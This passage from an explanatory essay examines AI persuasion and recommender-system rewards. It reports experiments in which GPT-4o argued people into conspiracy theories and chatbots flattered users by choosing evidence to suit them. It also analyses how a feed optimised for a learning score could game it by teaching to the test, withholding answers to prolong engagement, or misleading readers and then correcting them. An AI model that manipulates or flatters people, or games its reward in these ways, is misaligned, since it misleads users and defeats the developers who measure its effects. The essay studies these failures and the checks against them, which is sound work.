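A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Just the Facts* (2025), tested why the conversations worked. They varied the model's instructions and found that the conversations lost their effect when the model was prevented from using facts and evidence. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the method worked about equally well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. Both results suggest that people were responding to the arguments rather than the novelty or authority of an AI.

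But arguments can also persuade people of false claims. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. A version of the model without its usual safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version had very similar effects.

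People also rated the model more highly, and came to trust AI more, when it argued for the conspiracy theory. The table shows how three possible rewards would score the two versions. The ratings are based on the experiment, but the probabilities are invented.

| | Argues against a false theory | Argues for it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before and after | 50% to 38% | 50% to 62% |
| Reward for changing beliefs | 12 points | 12 points |
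| Reward for user ratings | Lower | Higher |
| Brier score before and after | 0.25 to 0.14 (better) | 0.25 to 0.38 (worse) |

A developer who rewarded both ratings and belief change would still have favoured the version that spread conspiracy theories. The other version does better only on the measure in the last row, which a developer can't calculate without knowing that the theory is false.

The model became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. People who had come to believe a theory stopped believing it after a second conversation that corrected the first.

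### Telling informing from manipulation

The same assistant can inform one person and mislead another in conversations of the same length, and both may leave satisfied and convinced. Telling the conversations apart requires looking at what the assistant said and why, or at whether the person's new belief later proves correct.

The last experiment shows that requiring accuracy makes a real difference. But checking claims one at a time isn't enough, because an assistant can mislead people with true examples, as in the number puzzle. A developer can test for this by asking the same question in the voices of two users with opposite opinions. Batista and Griffiths observe that chatbots tend to respond encouragingly whether someone asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. If the two users get different facts about the length of films, the assistant is choosing evidence to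 suit them. It can reasonably word its answers differently, or begin with the point that each user has got wrong.

Another check is to tell people that the assistant will take their side whatever they have done, and see whether the effect persists. Labelling a reply as AI-written doesn't test this, because people still don't know the assistant's aim. In the second of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but the replies affected their judgement just as much.

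At the end of the live chat experiment, the researchers told participants that they had assigned the chatbot's opinion in advance. It would have been useful to ask participants again, after this explanation, whether they had been in the right. If their confidence had fallen back, that would have shown that it depended on not knowing how the chatbot worked. By contrast, a person who learns that an assistant was meant to talk her out of a conspiracy theory can still examine its evidence and find it convincing. The test wouldn't be decisive, though, because first impressions can persist even after people learn that those impressions had no basis.

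It also matters whether people can check an assistant's reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's model replied to the specific evidence each person gave, which that person could look up. An assistant that makes 20 claims in ten minutes is harder to check. If six of the 20 are false and a reader looks up two at random, she has about a 48% chance of finding no errors. Fewer claims with clear sources would be easier to check, but rewarding an assistant for changing beliefs would discourage this if people are persuaded by the number of claims.

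The last check is whether people still endorse a conversation after they learn what it got wrong or left out. Asking beforehand doesn't work, since most of the Claude users who adopted false beliefs were still content with them. Ana might give a thumbs-up to an assistant that encouraged her to insist on antibiotics, then read the article about colds and change her mind about both the antibiotics and the assistant. If the assistant had instead explained why her doctor refused to prescribe them, the article would only confirm the explanation.

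In a personal conflict, the closest thing to a correction may be the other person's account of what happened. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies were much less likely to mention or consider the other person's point of view, so hearing that person's account could well change how users judge those replies.

A correction is also an attempt to persuade, and it can be wrong. In the conspiracy experiments, the model could have "corrected" people in either direction. If it had misled people after an accurate conversation, they would have sincerely rejected that conversation. This check therefore works only for questions with a reliable answer. Many political questions don't have one, but a developer can still test whether the assistant gives both sides the same facts.

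## Using a measure of learning as a reward

A service that can test what some readers learn could reward its ranking system for teaching them, instead of for clicks, approval or changes of mind. The service could test readers on only a tiny share of what they read, so a model would have to predict what they learned from the rest. This reward would probably improve a feed at first, but a ranking system optimized hard enough for it can raise test scores without teaching people more. Somebody also has to decide which answers count as right.

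### From test answers to a ranking

The method would resemble Meta's survey pipeline, with quiz answers in place of ratings. The service picks some posts at random and runs a lift survey on each, with a question about the post's subject. A model then learns from the answers to predict any reader's Brier score with and without a given post:

predicted gain = predicted Brier score without the post − predicted Brier score with it

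The service adds this to the score it already uses:

total score = engagement score + weight × predicted gain

The table uses a weight of 0.5 for both the accurate article on antibiotics (post A) and the claim about a hidden cure (post B). The engagement scores come from the version of the opening example in which post B ranked first, and Ben's scores are the same as Ana's. The predicted gains are invented.

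| Reader and post | Engagement score | Predicted gain | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, post A | 0.319 | 0.20 | 0.419 |
| Ana, post B | 0.351 | −0.04 | 0.331 |
| Ben, post A | 0.319 | 0 | 0.319 |
| Ben, post B | 0.351 | −0.01 | 0.346 |

Post A now ranks first for Ana. Ben still sees post B first, because the model predicts that it will hardly affect his beliefs. The formula ignores the chance that he will forward post B to someone who believes it. Ana and Ben have identical reading records, so the model also needs information about what each already believes, such as earlier quiz answers.

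In the earlier example, measuring the effect of one widely read article took about 14,000 answers. So the model has to learn from many posts at once, and its prediction for any single post will be rough.

### What a weak prediction delivers

Suppose the correlation between predicted and true gains is 0.3. That is about as good as the best measure of behaviour in the web search study, and better than the 0.2 that one platform reported for its predictions of survey answers. Suppose also that both gains are standardised, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and are jointly normal, so that both follow bell curves and a straight line relates them. Then:

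expected true gain = 0.3 × predicted gain

Items that the model rates two standard deviations above average have a mean true learning gain of 0.6 standard deviations above average. About 26% of them teach less than the average item. If the service picks the highest-rated of 1,000 candidates, that item's predicted gain is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average and its true gain about 1. Items reach the top partly because they teach well and partly because the model overestimates them, and overestimation contributes more when the correlation between predicted and true gains is weaker.

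A gain of 0.6 is still worth having, and the service can get much of it while giving up little engagement. The next table shows items two standard deviations above average on a score that combines engagement with predicted learning, assuming engagement is unrelated to both predicted and true learning.

| Weight on predicted learning | Average engagement | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
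| 0.5 | 1.79 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Predicted learning only | 0 | 0.60 |

A weight of 0.5 reduces engagement by about a tenth and achieves nearly half of the possible gain in learning. Engagement would fall further if people tended to avoid posts that teach them something.

All these figures assume that the correlation stays at 0.3 once the service ranks by the predictions. If the correlation fell to 0.1, the item at two standard deviations would deliver 0.2, and if it became negative, the learning term would do harm.

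### Why the correlation can weaken

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies systems whose reward leaves out some of what people care about. In one example, a recommender's designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diverse content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100 because attention and screen space are limited. The reward covers only revenue and engagement quality. The table follows one possible path from an invented starting point.

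| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum reward | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Reward and total value rise together at first, so a team that checked early would find a strong positive correlation. After the second row, each increase in the reward lowers total value because the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh the gains. In the researchers' example, total value eventually falls below its starting point whichever two of the four attributes the reward covers. A learning term would add something important to a feed's reward, but readers' time and any knowledge that isn't tested could still suffer.

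Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a fixed, incomplete reward can leave people arbitrarily badly off, but only under three conditions. The system has to keep going until its reward is as high as possible. Moving far enough in any direction has to be impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. Something the reward omits has to be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. In the table, nothing can fall below zero, so the loss is limited.

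One remedy is to make the system hold everything outside its reward constant, but nobody could list everything that a feed affects. Another is to keep revising the reward so that it covers whatever would currently add the most value for the resources it takes. In the table, revenue and engagement quality are the right targets at first, but by the second row all four attributes matter equally and the system should stop. Revising the reward works only if the system wastes nothing and changes the feed slowly enough for people to keep up. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this research among several works on limiting how hard a system optimises. A service could limit optimisation by capping the learning term.

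Medicine has a similar problem with surrogate outcomes, quick measurements that stand in for slower and more important ones. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but more than twice as many patients died on them as on the placebo.

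In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a valid surrogate. Once researchers know the surrogate's value, knowing which treatment a patient received must not improve their prediction of the true outcome. For feeds, two rankings that produce the same quiz scores would have to leave readers equally well informed. Quiz scores would fail this condition if one feed explained a subject and another displayed the quiz answers, since readers of both could score the same while only the first group understood the subject.

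Rewarding engagement as well as learning creates a further risk. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a reward that gives even slight credit for a step towards a goal can make a system stay at that step. Suppose the feed earns 10 points for fully answering Ana's question, but she then stays away for 20 days, so it averages 0.5 points a day. If it instead shows her explanations that never quite answer the question, it earns 1 point a day for as long as she keeps reading. A system that maximises its average reward will withhold the answer.

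Creators will also respond to the reward. If posts that look like lessons rank higher, creators will make more of them, whether or not the posts teach anything. Their response can also be good. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge predicts that its rankings would have larger effects on a real platform, partly because journalists and politicians might change what they write to rank well.

To notice a weakening correlation, the service would have to keep testing randomly chosen posts, including some that it would have ranked low. If it tested only the top-ranked posts, the correlation would look weak even if nothing had changed, because the predictions for those posts are all similar.

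### Teaching the test

Suppose a health feed can teach each reader 20 new facts a month out of 1,000 worth knowing, and the service tests readers on 50 of the 1,000. If the feed chooses facts without regard to the test, test scores and readers' knowledge of all 1,000 facts both rise by 2 percentage points. If it teaches only tested facts, test scores rise by 40 points, while knowledge of all 1,000 still rises by 2.

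Hiding the questions from engineers and creators wouldn't prevent this, since the ranking model can learn which posts raise scores from readers' answers. The service therefore needs a separate set of questions that it never uses for training. If scores rose 40 points on the training questions but only 2 on the reserved ones, the difference would reveal the problem. The service also needs to replace questions regularly, because readers will share them and creators will post the answers.

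People have to write and check new questions. The questions also vary in difficulty, which makes scores from different months hard to compare. Outsiders can't judge whether the questions are fair while they are secret, but the service could publish them after it stops using them.

Delayed tests reduce the reward for facts that readers memorise and quickly forget. But a test after a month delays the reward by a month, which makes it harder to work out which posts led to it. In the browser extension experiment, people saw about 3,500 items a month.

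### Gains that come too easily

A reward for improvement favours readers with low first scores. This is often right, as when Ana needs the article on antibiotics and Ben doesn't. But some low scores are due to bad luck. If people guess the answers to ten true-or-false questions, about 17% of them get three or fewer right, and those people average 2.6. If they guessed again on a second test, they would average 5. A service that picked these people for its new feed could report an average improvement of 2.4 points without having taught them anything.

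A permanent comparison group fixes this if the service selects its members in the same way and leaves them on an ordinary feed. They would also improve by 2.4 points, so the measured effect would be zero. However, these people miss out on any real benefits of the new feed, and dropouts can still bias the comparison.

A system could gain by misinforming readers and then correcting them. Suppose a reader gives a true claim an 80% probability, drops to 40% after a misleading post and returns to 80% after a correction. Her Brier score worsens from 0.04 to 0.36 and then recovers to 0.04. If the service rewards improvements and ignores losses, the system earns 0.32 for the correction, although the reader is back where she started. If losses count too, the two changes cancel out, but the service has to measure both. If it tests readers only before and after posts labelled as educational, it will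 miss the harm from a misleading post without that label.

A recommender can also earn a high reward by teaching readers the answers to easy questions. One sentence can teach most readers the capital of Kazakhstan, but many readers would still misunderstand inflation after a long article about it. If the reward counts both equally, the recommender will fill the feed with facts like capitals. Outsiders could choose the questions and their weights in advance, but they would have to decide how much inflation matters compared with geography.

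A feed can also improve scores by making readers more certain without giving them reasons. If a test covers only settled facts, readers who are 100% sure of every accepted answer get a perfect score, whether they understand the evidence or trust whoever stated it. The service could add questions on which the evidence is mixed. Suppose ten claims are each 70% likely to be true on the available evidence, and seven turn out to be true. A reader who gives each claim 70% gets an average Brier score of 0.21, while one who is certain of all ten gets 0.30. The service may have to wait months for the outcomes, though. Auditors could instead ask a small sample of readers to explain their answers, but marking explanations takes much longer than scoring probabilities.

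### Subjects with no answer key

Posts on subjects without agreed answers gain no points from the learning term, however good they are. Suppose an essay on religion has an engagement score of 0.33, and a typical post about health has an engagement score of 0.30 and a predicted learning gain of 0.10. If the learning term has a weight of 0.5, the health post scores 0.35 and ranks above the essay. If this happens throughout the feed, readers will see less about religion, art and ethics because tests of those subjects are harder to write.

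The service could avoid this by subtracting the subject's average predicted gain from each post's prediction. The typical health post would then get no bonus, and the essay would stay ahead. The learning term would still favour better health posts over worse ones. But the feed would lose a useful way to teach people, moving them from subjects they know to subjects they don't. Creators might also mislabel their posts to compete in a subject with a lower average.

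### Who decides what is true

Many people wouldn't trust a platform to decide which answers are correct. Even work on the general design of feeds attracts political suspicion. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *Knight-Georgetown Institute Aims to 'Reshape Information Environment' With Litigation, Legislation* places the institute in a network that it accuses of trying to "reassert centralized influence over public attitudes". The article comes from a hostile advocacy group and is not good evidence about the institute, but the concern about centralized influence applies more strongly to a learning reward, because the purpose of that reward is to change what people believe.

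Errors in the answer key would also spread quickly. Early in 2020, US health officials advised healthy people against wearing masks, then recommended masks in April. A feed rewarded for teaching the official advice in March would have demoted posts that questioned it, even though officials were about to change it.

One reply is that every feed needs some rule for choosing posts. Stray and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids bad results without also defining good ones. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks current feeds are neutral, but part of the objection remains, because a platform can rank by engagement without taking an official position on masks.

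Readers could choose their own goals. If Ana asked to understand interest rates, the service would reward the feed only for what she learned about them. This gives her more say over what the feed teaches her, but somebody else still has to write the correct answers. The control also has to work. Stray and colleagues point out that fake controls can make people more satisfied without improving anything, and that people may not notice even large effects of real controls. Readers can also choose goals that harm them, as when someone with an eating disorder asks for dieting videos.

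If a test asks readers for forecasts, such as whether the central bank will cut interest rates, nobody has to know the right answer in advance. But whoever picks the questions can still favour one side. A test with ten questions about crimes by immigrants and none about other crimes would reward a feed for concentrating on crimes by immigrants, even if every answer was correct. Forecasts are also a poor way to test knowledge of history or medicine.

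An independent board could set the questions, as exam boards do for schools. Supporters of opposing parties might each propose some, and the board would keep those whose answers both sides accepted before seeing any results. This test would be hard to accuse of favouring one party. But it would leave out many questions that divide voters, and it could include errors both sides believe, as Community Notes can. Letting readers switch off the learning term would limit the harm from such errors, though readers who didn't know about an error would have no reason to do so.

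### What policymakers ask platforms to measure

Current proposals mostly avoid ruling on what is true. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports the recommendations of experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute. The experts want platforms to publish the data and weights behind their rankings and the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users. They also want platforms to publish the metrics used to judge the teams that design feeds, since companies often reward those teams for short-term gains in usage. The institute's two-page summary, also titled *Better Feeds* (2025), says that finding out what users value requires data other than engagement, such as surveys.

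Moehring and colleagues also want platforms to run continuous holdout experiments, in which some users keep an old design for at least 12 months while everyone else gets the changes. Platforms would publish the combined results, and independent auditors would check them.

None of the report's main recommendations includes tests of knowledge, but a randomly chosen holdout group would provide the comparison that such tests need. A platform could quiz both the holdout group and other users to find out whether a year of design changes had left users better informed. It still wouldn't know whether the feed as a whole informed them, because both groups would be using some version of it.

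The European Union has concentrated on addictive design. In *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, Isola (2026) notes that the term has no precise definition and describes it as a combination of design features, user data and algorithms that keeps people on a service for as long as possible.

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, add effective screen-time breaks and change its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The Commission made similar demands of Facebook and Instagram in July, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

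The Commission's public case against TikTok has relied partly on engagement figures. According to TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*, a spokesperson said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on the app, and that 13- to 18-year-olds use it more than any other platform after midnight. These figures are a reasonable basis for concern about sleep, but they don't show what the children learned.

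Two proposed EU laws would go further. National Law Review's *The EU KIDS Act* describes a proposal from September 2026 that would limit infinite scroll for minors, regulate the default settings of recommender systems and require independent audits of the largest platforms. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed in November, would let adults switch off four kinds of feature, according to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026):

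- autoplay and other uninterrupted viewing without regular breaks
- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity
- rewards for using a service at set times or more often
- features that simulate personal relationships

Some members of the European Parliament object that an off switch leaves users to turn off addictive features themselves. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that the Social Democrats want these features to stay off until a user explicitly agrees to them.

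*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Counting time would capture harm that belief tests miss, such as the roughly 19 extra minutes Ana spent waiting for reviews of washing machines.

None of the duties in these accounts would require a platform to find out what its users know. A platform could comply with all of them and cut Ana's time on its feed by an hour a day, but still show her post B.
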